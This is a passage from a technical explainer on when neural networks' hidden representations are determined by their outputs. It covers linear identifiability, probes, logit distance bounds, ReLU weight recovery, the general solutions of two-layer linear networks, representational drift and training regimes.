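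1. Choose a reference label y₀ and another label y₁. When we divide one probability by the other, the sum cancels. Taking the logarithm gives log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₀|x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x).
2. The second model has the same probabilities, so (g′(y₁) − g′(y₀))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x).
3. Repeat this for M different labels, and make each model's M difference vectors the columns of a square matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
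4. If L′ has an inverse, f′(x) = A·f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the label weights, so the same matrix works for every input. It is invertible if L is.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 labels whose difference vectors point in M independent directions. GPT-2 has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, but an image classifier with ten labels and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer does not. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues prove that a linear map still relates the parts of the hidden vectors that affect the outputs, while the remaining parts can differ in any way. With ten labels, at most nine dimensions affect the probabilities, so at least 503 of the 512 can vary freely.

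Suppose a network has two-dimensional hidden vectors and three labels, with weights (0,0) for "cat", (1,0) for "dog" and (0,1) for "bird". The log of the probability ratio of "dog" to "cat" is then the first coordinate of the hidden vector, and that of "bird" to "cat" is the second, so we can calculate the hidden vector from the probabilities. If the "bird" weights are (1,1) instead, a hidden vector (a, b) must become (a, b − a) to give the same probabilities. Two inputs with hidden vectors (1,0) and (0,1) now have (1,−1) and (0,1), and the cosine between them has changed from 0 to −0.71.

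An invertible matrix can stretch, shear, rotate or reflect the arrangement, but it can't bend it. Parallel lines stay parallel, midpoints stay midpoints, and distinct points stay distinct, but lengths, angles and nearest neighbours can change. A linear probe with weights w on the first model gives the same results as one with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the second. So as long as the diversity condition holds, whether a linear probe can read a property from the last layer depends only on the model's outputs.

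Marconato and colleagues prove similar results for several linear patterns found in language models. Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have the pattern or none do. In one well-known pattern, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the dimensions that affect the output, this happens exactly when the log ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. We could therefore, in principle, test for this pattern using only the model's output probabilities.

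Separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close to linear the relation between their representations is. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of two models' activations that correlate best. The mean correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the two representations and 0 if they have no linear relation. In small image models, this mean rose with more training, more data and more neurons. In four released versions of GPT-2, the last hidden layer was much more similar between models than any of three earlier layers. These four models have different sizes and don't give the same probabilities, so the result fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly. The theorem also doesn't explain the similarity that remains in the earlier layers.

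### Why outputs don't fix the angle between two concepts

Interpretability researchers often represent a concept by a direction, such as the average difference between the label weights of word pairs like "king" and "queen". Two directions at right angles don't show that their concepts are unrelated, because the angle can change without changing the model's output probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ask what such geometric notions mean in a language model. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, for any invertible matrix B and constant vector c, we can replace g(y) with B(g(y) − c) and f(x) with (B⁻¹)ᵀf(x) without changing the probabilities.

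The outputs therefore fix the inner product of a hidden vector with the difference between two labels' weight vectors, but not the inner product of two hidden vectors or of two concept directions. In the example above, the direction from "cat" to "dog" is at right angles to the direction from "cat" to "bird" in one model and at 45 degrees to it in the other, although the two models give identical probabilities.

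In their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park and colleagues respond by defining a different inner product, the "causal inner product". Under it, two concepts are at right angles whenever they are causally separable, meaning that one can vary without the other. For example, a word's language can plausibly vary without changing the sex of the person it describes. This gives angles a clear meaning, but it depends on which concepts are separable, and we can't judge that from the fact that two networks have equal outputs.

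According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat two representations as the same whenever an invertible matrix relates them, it makes sense to say that a concept has a direction, but not that two directions are at right angles.

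This freedom is consistent with the previous section, where a transformer with RMSNorm allowed only rotations and reflections of the residual stream. The theorem covers every possible function f, while a particular architecture can produce only some of them. If we move the learned scales into the final matrix, RMSNorm gives every last-layer vector the same length. A matrix that preserves the length of enough different vectors must be a rotation or reflection, so two such transformers with equal probabilities (and enough diversity) also have equal inner products in this layer. This holds only for the vector before the scales. Cosines measured after the scales depend on how the model divides its weights between the scales and the final matrix.

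### When the outputs are close but not equal

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal probabilities, by the usual measure of closeness, without having hidden layers that are nearly linearly related. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, we take the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each label, weight it by the first model's probability, and add up the results.

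The counterexample resembles the circle of labels. All the label weights have the same length but different directions, and each hidden vector points most nearly towards its own label. The second model is made by swapping the labels' directions and moving the hidden vectors with them. Both models then favour the same label for every input, but the labels have different neighbours. As the label weights get longer while the hidden vectors stay fixed, each model gives nearly all the probability to the favoured label, so the KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero. In a numerical version, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

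A small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee similar hidden vectors, because the four-step proof uses the log ratios of all the labels, including very unlikely ones. Suppose one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat, and the other gives it one in a billion. The log ratio differs by 6.9, which could mean a large difference between the hidden vectors, but it adds only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence. The usual cross-entropy training loss is similarly insensitive to such differences. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss on data with one label per input, yet have last layers that are far from linearly related.

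They also found an example in trained networks, by training an image classifier with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10 several times. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which isn't small. The example therefore shows that equally good models can differ in this way, but not that trained models with nearly equal probabilities do. Two dimensions also leave room for only two close neighbours per class, which makes a change of neighbours easier to notice than in a wide layer.

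Other measures of closeness between models' outputs can guarantee similar representations. The 2025 paper gives one based on how much differences in log-probability vary, but the guarantee applies only when this distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. The threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0001 for 4,096. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

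A simpler measure appears in the sequel by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They shift each model's logits so that they sum to zero for every input, then take the root mean square distance d between the two models' logit vectors. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits in the direction that ranks M-th by variance. The guarantee is weak if the logits hardly vary in that direction, because a small error can then hide a large difference between the hidden vectors.

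If every label has probability at least τ, a small KL divergence limits the logit distance d, since d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But if τ is one in a million, this factor is about 760 million. The paper also shows that the 1/τ dependence is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors.

A distillation experiment, in which student networks learned to copy a teacher's outputs, tested the practical consequences. The teacher classified artificial pictures of birds into 33 classes, and its training also made 33 values of visual attributes, such as crest colour, linearly readable from its last layer. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the bird classes. One group minimised the KL divergence, another the absolute differences between logits, and a third the squared differences.

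| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL students classified birds slightly better than their teacher, but a linear probe recovered almost no information about the attributes from them (random guessing would give 0.03). The logit students kept most of this information, although their training included no attribute labels. A probe that works on the teacher may therefore fail on a distilled student of equal accuracy.

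The experiment doesn't cleanly separate geometry from behaviour. The logit students ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so part of the difference in the table may arise because the KL students copied the teacher's probabilities less well. Nielsen and colleagues warn that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be noise, which a logit student would also copy. They haven't yet tested the method on language models.

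### Recovering ReLU weights from the bends in the function

Nielsen and colleagues describe identifying the representations in layers before the last as, in general, an open problem. ReLU networks are a partial exception, because each ReLU neuron can leave a visible bend in the network's function where the neuron switches on or off.

A network with one input and one neuron computes 3·ReLU(2x − 4). Its output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, −2, and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, 6. We can't distinguish this network from 6·ReLU(x − 2) by its outputs, because rescaling the weights and bias in this way leaves the function unchanged.

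With two inputs, a neuron a·ReLU(w·x + b) bends the network's function along the straight line w·x + b = 0. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The vector w is perpendicular to the line, and the function's gradient changes by a·w across it. If a network has one hidden layer and no two neurons bend the function along the same line, we can recover every neuron, except for the neurons' order and scale, by finding all the lines and measuring the changes in gradient.

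The bend doesn't show which side of the line the neuron is active on. A group of neurons can therefore switch sides if the resulting changes to the output cancel, as they did for the three neurons in the previous section. Randomly chosen weights rarely allow this. When they don't, the function determines which inputs activate each neuron, but not how strongly.

In a deeper network, later neurons can switch on along lines that bend. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The output neuron switches on along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 if both inputs are positive, and along x₁ = 1 if x₂ is negative, because h₂ is then zero. The line therefore bends at (1,0), where it meets x₂ = 0, the line along which h₂ switches on. The bend shows that the output neuron takes h₂ as an input, and its angle gives the relative weights of h₁ and h₂. In favourable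 cases, we can work out which layer each neuron belongs to and how the neurons connect by tracing which lines bend where they meet others.

This reconstruction fails when a neuron leaves no bend or too little of one. Deep networks can easily contain such neurons:

- A neuron that never switches on, such as ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1), has no effect on the output. We can change its outgoing weights freely, and its incoming weights too as long as it stays off.
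- A neuron that never switches off acts as a linear function. If a layer contains h₁ + h₂ + 1 and h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and the output adds them up, we could replace them with h₁ + 1 and h₁ + 3h₂ + 1. All four are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the sum is 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 2 in both cases.
- A neuron's bend disappears wherever all the later neurons that read it are off. In the example above, h₁ switches on along the whole line x₁ = 0, but the output shows a bend there only where x₂ is greater than 1.

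These hidden symmetries depend on the particular weights, unlike reordering and rescaling, which work in every ReLU network. Replacing the two neurons that are always on can also change the angles between hidden vectors in ways that rescaling alone can't. We therefore can't assume that a deep network's function determines its neurons just because it uses ReLU.

### Knowing the outputs only on some data

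We can find the bends only if we can choose any input and see the exact output. We learn much less from a fixed dataset, because a bend can lie anywhere between two data points, and there may be more than one. For example, the two XOR networks give the same outputs for all four inputs, but the difference network bends along x₁ = x₂, while the sum network bends along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.

The proof for the last hidden layer works on one input at a time, and the matrix A comes from the label weights alone. So if two models satisfy the diversity condition and give exactly the same probabilities on a dataset, A relates their last hidden vectors on that dataset, even if the models behave quite differently elsewhere. Matching labels or accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the proof uses the values of the log ratios.

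But a good linear fit between two models on a small dataset doesn't show that they are related. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that, when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs, an invertible matrix can turn any full-rank representation into any other. For example, given any two sets of 500 linearly independent vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, some invertible matrix turns one set into the other, even if the vectors are random. A perfect fit in 768 dimensions is evidence of a relationship only if there are more than 768 inputs.

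## The full range of solutions in a two-layer linear network

A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity is simple enough that Braun and colleagues could write down a formula for all the weight settings that produce a given set of outputs. For most networks, nobody can list all these settings. The formula shows how much freedom the hidden layer has, and how much of that freedom disappears if we also require small weights or resistance to noise.

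### Three kinds of input direction

The network computes W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ produces the hidden vector h = W₁x, and W₂ reads the output from it. The training inputs form the columns of a matrix X and their target outputs the columns of a matrix Y. A solution is any pair of weight matrices with the lowest possible mean squared error on this set. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, the solutions are exactly the pairs that satisfy

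W₂W₁XXᵀ = YXᵀ,

which is the usual condition for linear regression. The result assumes nothing about the data or the training method. All solutions give the same outputs on the training inputs, but they may differ on other inputs.

The smallest matrix that can take the place of W₂W₁ here is YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The singular value decomposition, YX⁺ = USVᵀ, breaks this matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads one input direction (a column of V), multiplies it by a strength (an entry of the diagonal matrix S) and writes to one output direction (a column of U). The input directions then fall into three groups:

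- Relevant directions are the ones that the channels read.
- Irrelevant directions vary in the training data, but the best linear prediction ignores them.
- Unobserved directions never occur in the training data.

Suppose each input is a three-pixel image, and the training set contains only (1,0,0) with target 1 and (0,1,0) with target 0. Then the first pixel is relevant, the second is irrelevant and the third is unobserved. In images of handwritten digits, a corner pixel that is always black is also unobserved.

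### The terms of the general solution

Every solution has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁P_i + Γ₂P_u

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

where H = W₁X holds the hidden vectors of the training inputs, and P_i and P_u pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input. The terms have the following roles:

- Q√S Vᵀ carries the relevant directions into the hidden layer. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, so it can stretch and shear them as well as rotate them. Braun and colleagues call this term and its readout the core.
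- Γ₁P_i and Γ₂P_u carry the irrelevant and unobserved directions into the hidden layer. Γ₂ can be any matrix, and Γ₁ is nearly as free.
- U√S Q⁺ undoes Q and produces the required output.
- Ψ cancels the error that arises when irrelevant directions overlap with the core. Written out, it is −U√S Q⁺Γ₁P_i[(I − QQ⁺)Γ₁P_i]⁺.
- Γ₃(I − HH⁺) reads hidden directions that no training input reaches, so Γ₃ can be any matrix.

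In the three-pixel example, suppose the network has two hidden neurons and maps (1,0,0) to the hidden vector (1,0). The core readout then outputs the first neuron's value. If the network maps the irrelevant input (0,1,0) to (1,1), this readout gives 1 instead of 0. Ψ corrects the error by subtracting the second neuron's value, so the full readout is (1,−1) and the outputs for the two inputs are 1 and 0, respectively. The network can map the third pixel anywhere in the hidden layer without changing the training error. For example, if it maps (0,0,1) to (5,0), it outputs 5 for that image.

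The correction Ψ exists only if the irrelevant inputs also reach hidden directions outside the core, so that the readout has something to subtract. Braun and colleagues state this as a rank condition, that the irrelevant inputs must span at least as many dimensions outside the core as inside it. This is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the training set also contains (0,0,1), with target 0, and the hidden vectors of the three inputs are (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The irrelevant inputs now span one dimension inside the core and one outside, which satisfies the condition, but no readout can give the first two inputs different outputs. The full requirement is that any combination of irrelevant inputs that vanishes outside the core also vanishes inside it. The slip doesn't affect the minimum-norm results below, because those solutions drop the irrelevant inputs.

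### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues single out three classes within the general solutions, each of which minimises a different quantity. In the table, ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A.

| Class | Quantity minimised | Behaviour that all members share | RSM on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None beyond the training error | Outputs on the training inputs | Almost any |
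| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | The whole function | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Outputs on the training inputs | Only one |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | The whole function | Only one |

A least-squares solution must output zero for every unobserved direction. In the three-pixel example with the readout (1,−1), it could do so by mapping (0,0,1) to (0,0) or (1,1), but not to (5,0). All least-squares solutions therefore compute the same function, which is the strictest of the four grades of unchanged behaviour. But this doesn't restrict the hidden vectors of the training inputs at all, since those inputs have no unobserved part. In both the general and the least-squares class,

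H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁P_iX,

and we can still choose Q and Γ₁ almost freely. The hidden vectors of the two training images can be at any angle except 0 or 180 degrees.

The two classes differ in whether more tests can expose hidden differences between their solutions. *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?*, a conference tutorial by Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026), distinguishes differences that held-out data can uncover from those that preserve the function on every input. Testing the image (0,0,1) would reveal a network that outputs 5 for it, but no test of outputs can distinguish two least-squares solutions with different matrices Q.

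Braun and colleagues illustrate this freedom with 16 items in a hierarchy of concepts. Each item has a random input vector, and the network must output the item's position in the hierarchy as 31 yes-or-no answers. For a pea, it must answer yes to "alive", "plant" and "vegetable", and no to "animal" and "tree". The hidden layer has 16 neurons, so its activations for all the items form a 16-by-16 table, which we can draw as an image. The researchers chose weights for which this image shows an elephant, then used gradient descent to adjust them until the network solved the task. The resulting RSM has a lot of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

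The picture can't be completely arbitrary, because items whose outputs are linearly independent need linearly independent hidden vectors. An image in which two such items have identical columns can therefore only be approximated, but the approximation can be as close as we like if the readout weights can be large enough.

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-agnostic if its RSM depends on which solution we choose, and task-specific if the training data alone determine its RSM. The term "task-agnostic" is slightly misleading, because even a hidden layer that depicts an elephant contains everything the readout needs to solve the task.

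### Why small norms leave only one RSM

In the three-pixel example, call the hidden vectors of the two training images q and g, and the readout a. The outputs require a·q = 1 and a·g = 0. A minimum representation-norm solution makes |q|² + |g|² + |a|² as small as possible. The vector g contributes nothing to the output, so it must be zero. For the other two,

|q|² + |a|² ≥ 2|q||a| ≥ 2a·q = 2,

with equality only if a and q are the same vector and have length 1. We can still point q in any direction, but the RSM must be [[1,0],[0,0]].

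The same argument applies to each channel of a larger network. A channel of strength s adds least to the weight norm when the two layers share it equally, with a factor of √s each. The hidden vectors of a minimum weight-norm solution are therefore R√S VᵀX, where R is any matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Since RᵀR = I, the RSM is XᵀVSVᵀX, which does not depend on R. So the hidden vectors of two such networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection of all the vectors together.

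A minimum representation-norm solution does the same with the channels of the training outputs, YX⁺X, instead of those of the weight matrix. Its RSM is the matrix square root of the table of inner products between the outputs, meaning that the RSM multiplied by itself gives that table. The inputs therefore affect this geometry only through the outputs, while the minimum weight-norm geometry also depends directly on how similar the inputs are.

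For example, suppose a network must map (1,0) to (1,0) and (1,1) to (0,1). The cosine between the inputs is 0.71, and the cosine between the targets is 0. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the cosine between the hidden vectors is also 0. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the RSM is [[2,1],[1,3]] divided by √5, which gives a cosine of 0.41. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that all input directions are uncorrelated and vary equally, the RSMs of the two solutions differ only in scale.

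On the hierarchy task, the activations in both minimum-norm classes look like random noise when drawn as an image, because R is arbitrary, but the RSMs still reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the RSM mixes the hierarchy with the similarities between the random inputs. An analyst who looked only at individual neurons would find structure in the elephant network but miss it in these two.

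### Input noise and parameter noise

To explain why a network, artificial or biological, might end up with small norms, Braun and colleagues looked for practical advantages of task-specific representations. They found that any advantage depends on where noise enters the network.

Suppose we add random noise ξ to an input, with mean zero and variance σ² in each entry. The error becomes

W₂W₁(x + ξ) − y = (W₂W₁x − y) + W₂W₁ξ.

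When we square this and average over the noise, the cross term vanishes because ξ has mean zero, so the noise adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss. This term depends only on the product W₂W₁, so any Q that cancels in the product leaves it unchanged. The least-squares solutions minimise it, and their RSMs can be almost anything. Robustness to noisy inputs is therefore not evidence that the hidden layer reflects the task.

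Noise in the weights is different. If we add random matrices E₁ and E₂ to W₁ and W₂, the output for x changes by

W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x + E₂E₁x.

Noise in the first layer passes through the readout, so its effect on the loss grows with ‖W₂‖². Noise in the readout multiplies the hidden activations, so its effect grows with ‖W₁X‖². The last term adds the same amount to the expected loss for every solution of a given width. With suitable variances for E₁ and E₂, the expected loss is

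(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant) / 2P,

where P is the number of training inputs. This is smallest for the minimum representation-norm solutions and no others. Other variances weight the two norms differently, which enlarges or shrinks the whole hidden layer but doesn't change its angles.

The two-input example from the first section shows the difference. There, the first layer was Q = [[1,k],[0,1]] with k = 1, and the readout was its inverse. With other values of k, we get:

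| k | Cosine between the hidden vectors | ‖W₂W₁‖² (input noise) | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² (parameter noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 2 | 204 |

All three networks compute the same function and are equally sensitive to noisy inputs. But the network that represents the two inputs almost identically needs large readout weights of opposite sign to separate them, so small errors in the weights cause large errors in the output.

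For whitened inputs, Braun and colleagues also prove that a combination of input and parameter noise favours the minimum-norm solutions. Without whitening, the best solution depends on the input statistics in a more complicated way, which they don't characterise explicitly.

They suggest that similar representations in brains and artificial networks may come from a shared need for robust parameters, or from training methods that favour small weights. The theorem makes this plausible, since synapses are noisy, but it only ranks the solutions by expected loss. It doesn't show whether a real system reaches the best-ranked ones.

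### Why test error doesn't favour a geometry

We might expect networks that generalise well to have hidden layers that reflect the task. Suppose that, of all the solutions for the training set, we keep only those with the lowest error on a second dataset. Braun and colleagues prove that these satisfy

W₂W₁ = YX⁺ + Z P_u,

where the second dataset determines Z as far as it can. Since P_u picks out unobserved directions, Z affects only how the network responds to features that were absent from the training set. Test error, like the effect of input noise, depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it can't distinguish between different choices of Q.

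In the three-pixel example, suppose the second dataset contains only (0,0,1), with target 4. Let q be the hidden vector of (1,0,0). Since a·q = 1, mapping (0,0,1) to the hidden vector 4q gives an output of 4 for any allowed q. The network then has no error on either dataset, and the angle between the hidden vectors of the two training images can vary as freely as before.

This result applies to a trained network whose readout stays fixed. The geometry can matter a great deal if someone later trains a new readout on the same hidden layer, particularly from few examples. Grant and colleagues propose studying such differences in geometry in their own right, under the name "representational plurality". In their tutorial, participants withhold part of the training data to reveal differences between networks that solve the same task with different geometries.

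### Random walks and representational drift

Braun and colleagues tested how these results affect common methods of comparison by moving networks randomly through the set of solutions. For least-squares solutions, each step added noise to both weight matrices, then used gradient descent and a correction to return to the solution set. For the minimum-norm classes, each step changed the rotation R. For minimum representation-norm solutions, it also changed the weights on unobserved directions. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and the task had 4 training examples.

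The first test used linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's hidden activations from another's. Neuroscientists use it to compare artificial networks with brain recordings. The accuracy of the predictions depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks best, even networks that computed a different function. Among networks that computed the same function, predictions were worst when a task-specific network predicted a task-agnostic one.

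This happens because task-specific networks with two outputs use only two hidden dimensions, while task-agnostic ones can preserve all the variation in the inputs. In a linear network, every hidden layer is a linear function of the input, so a layer that preserves the whole input can linearly predict any other. High linear predictivity may therefore mean only that the source network preserves all the variation in its inputs.

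The researchers also correlated the networks' tables of distances between hidden vectors, a standard form of representational similarity analysis. When either network was task-agnostic, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, even if both networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant between task-specific networks, but it was imperfect when one was a minimum weight-norm solution and the other a minimum representation-norm solution, even for the same function, because each class has its own table of distances. The size of the fluctuations may not be typical, since four inputs give only six distances to correlate.

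Finally, they trained a linear decoder to read the correct output from the hidden layer at the start of the walk, then kept it fixed. The decoder's error soon rose, although the network's own output hadn't changed. This can happen even when the RSM is constant, because the hidden vectors can still rotate, and the fixed decoder doesn't rotate with them as the network's own readout does.

Neuroscientists have observed something similar, called representational drift, in several animal species, brain regions and senses. The neural response to the same stimulus changes over time while perception and behaviour appear stable. The random walks show that drift doesn't necessarily mean the computation has changed. Many methods for teaching a network new tasks protect old knowledge by limiting changes to individual weights, but Braun and colleagues conclude that a network can in principle change its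 weights considerably without losing that knowledge.

The random walks use noise that the researchers added by hand. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows that ordinary training can also supply the noise. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a random sample of the data, so the weights keep moving slightly even after the error has stopped falling. In the paper's model of the olfactory system, this was enough to make the representations of stimuli drift with no measurable change in performance. The hidden vector of a stimulus wandered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, at a speed that depended on the stimulus, with small fluctuations around the sphere's surface. Drift could arise this way, but the study doesn't show that it does in animals.

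### Two elephants in a ReLU network

Braun and colleagues then tested whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They started from small weights, which tend to produce task-specific representations, and after training the RSM showed the images grouped by digit.

One experiment changed the weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, drawn as a 1,024-by-1,024 picture, resembled two elephants. It used constrained optimisation to keep the predicted label of every training image the same, but didn't constrain the values of the logits or the labels of new images. The experiment therefore shows that the activations can be reshaped under the third grade of unchanged behaviour, matching labels on a dataset, but gives little evidence about the stricter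 grades.

The other experiment used exact transformations and again produced a task-agnostic RSM. Three of these transformations preserve the output for every input: rescaling neurons, duplicating them, and adding silent neurons with random incoming weights, which the researchers call "nuisance" neurons. Duplicating every neuron only doubles each entry of the RSM, so the change in its pattern must come from the nuisance neurons or from unequal rescaling.

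A fourth transformation changes the weights on unobserved input directions, such as pixels that are black in every training image. Braun and colleagues classify it as exact, but it preserves the output only for inputs with no component in those directions. It also leaves the hidden vectors of the training images unchanged.

The researchers then added noise to networks trained from eight different random starting points, with the following effects on test error:

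| Transformation | Input noise | Parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | No added harm | Error rises faster than in the original |
| Nuisance neurons | No added harm | Error rises faster than in the original |
| Duplication | No added harm | Error rises faster, but less than with the other two |
| Weights on unobserved directions | Error rises | No added harm |

This matches the linear theory. Input noise brightens pixels that were always black, so the altered weights on them begin to affect the output. Parameter noise gives the nuisance neurons small outgoing weights, through which their random activations reach the output. Duplication does less damage because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. However, the networks with nuisance or duplicate neurons also had more weights for the noise to disturb, so their extra sensitivity may not come from geometry alone.

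With almost no noise, none of the transformations raised the test error, which the algebra already guarantees for rescaling, duplication and nuisance neurons.

### From linear to deep nonlinear networks

The theorems depend on linearity in several ways. In a linear network, a single matrix Q describes most of the freedom in the hidden layer, and the noise formulas are exact at any noise strength. With ReLU, noise can switch neurons on or off, so the expected loss no longer splits into sums of squares. No complete description of the solutions is available even for general two-layer nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues instead use known transformations, which have been shown to generate all the solutions only in certain artificial problems where one network learns to copy another.

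Theiss and colleagues extended part of the minimum-norm result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As before, a neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing its contribution to the output, so 3·ReLU(2x) can become (6/c)·ReLU(cx) for any positive c. The sum of the squared weights is smallest when both weights are √6, and the neuron then adds 6·ReLU(x)·ReLU(x′) to the RSM entry for inputs x and x′. The neuron also changes the slope of the network's function by 6. Minimizing the weights therefore makes each neuron's contribution to the RSM proportional to the size of the slope change it produces, and it removes neurons that don't affect the output.

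This leaves only one RSM if the network can reproduce the function without extra neurons that supply a missing linear term, and if there is only one way to choose which side of each bend the neurons are active on. Theiss and colleagues give a condition on the weights that guarantees the second requirement. All six two-neuron XOR solutions they analysed meet both requirements, so for each of these functions the minimum-weight RSM stays the same however many neurons we add. But the proof compares only networks related by the transformations they catalogue, and these may not connect all networks with the same function. It also doesn't cover changes that involve several layers, such as those that remove most of the geometry from one intermediate layer of a deep network.

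Knowing all the solutions isn't enough to know which ones training finds. For a related model with any number of linear layers, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that networks trained separately with stochastic gradient descent learn the same representations up to rotation, although most equally good solutions don't match in this way.

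## Which geometry ordinary training produces

Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so the hidden layer it produces depends on the starting weights and the path taken from them, as well as on the task. The size of the starting weights, weight decay, the optimiser and the statistics of the data all make some geometries more likely than others that would give the same outputs.

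### Starting weights and weight decay

Consider a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output, which must give 1 for the input (1,0) and 0 for (0,1). As in the three-pixel example, the two hidden vectors can be at any angle except 0 or 180 degrees. Gradient descent narrows this choice through a conservation law. If its steps are very small, the matrix

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

stays the same throughout training, so neither layer can grow much unless the other does too. The table shows what follows if we start the readout at zero and the hidden vectors at the same angle but in two different sizes.

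| | Large starting weights | Small starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors before training | (10,0) and (6,8) | (0.01,0) and (0.006,0.008) |
| Hidden vectors after training | Almost unchanged | About (1,0) and (0,0.008) |
| Readout after training | About (0.1,−0.075) | About (1,0) |
| Outputs after training | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

With large starting weights, a tiny readout is enough to produce the right outputs, and training ends before the first layer has moved noticeably. The cosine between the hidden vectors is still 0.6, a value we picked without regard to the task. Researchers call this the lazy regime. With small starting weights, both layers have to grow, and the error makes them grow only in the direction required to produce the right outputs. The hidden vector of the irrelevant input stays tiny, and the RSM ends up close to [[1,0],[0,0]], as in the minimum-norm solutions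 of the previous section. This is the rich regime. Many real networks fall between the two, and where they fall depends on their width and the scaling of their outputs as well as the size of their starting weights.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the linear network, this multiplies the conserved matrix by e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, about 14% of the matrix is left after 10,000 steps and almost none after 100,000. A network that starts in the lazy regime can therefore drift towards the minimum-norm geometry long after its error has stopped falling. Weight decay also changes the outputs slightly, because it keeps the weights too small to minimise the error. If the loss is half the squared error, λ = 0.1 lowers the first output in the example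 from 1 to 0.9.

A similar law holds for ReLU neurons. Without weight decay, the difference between the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights (including its bias) and the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant during training. Weight decay removes this difference, which moves each neuron towards the balanced scale of Theiss and colleagues' minimum-weight networks. This fixes the scale of each neuron, but training may still not find the smallest weights overall.

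### Why some axes of the residual stream stand out

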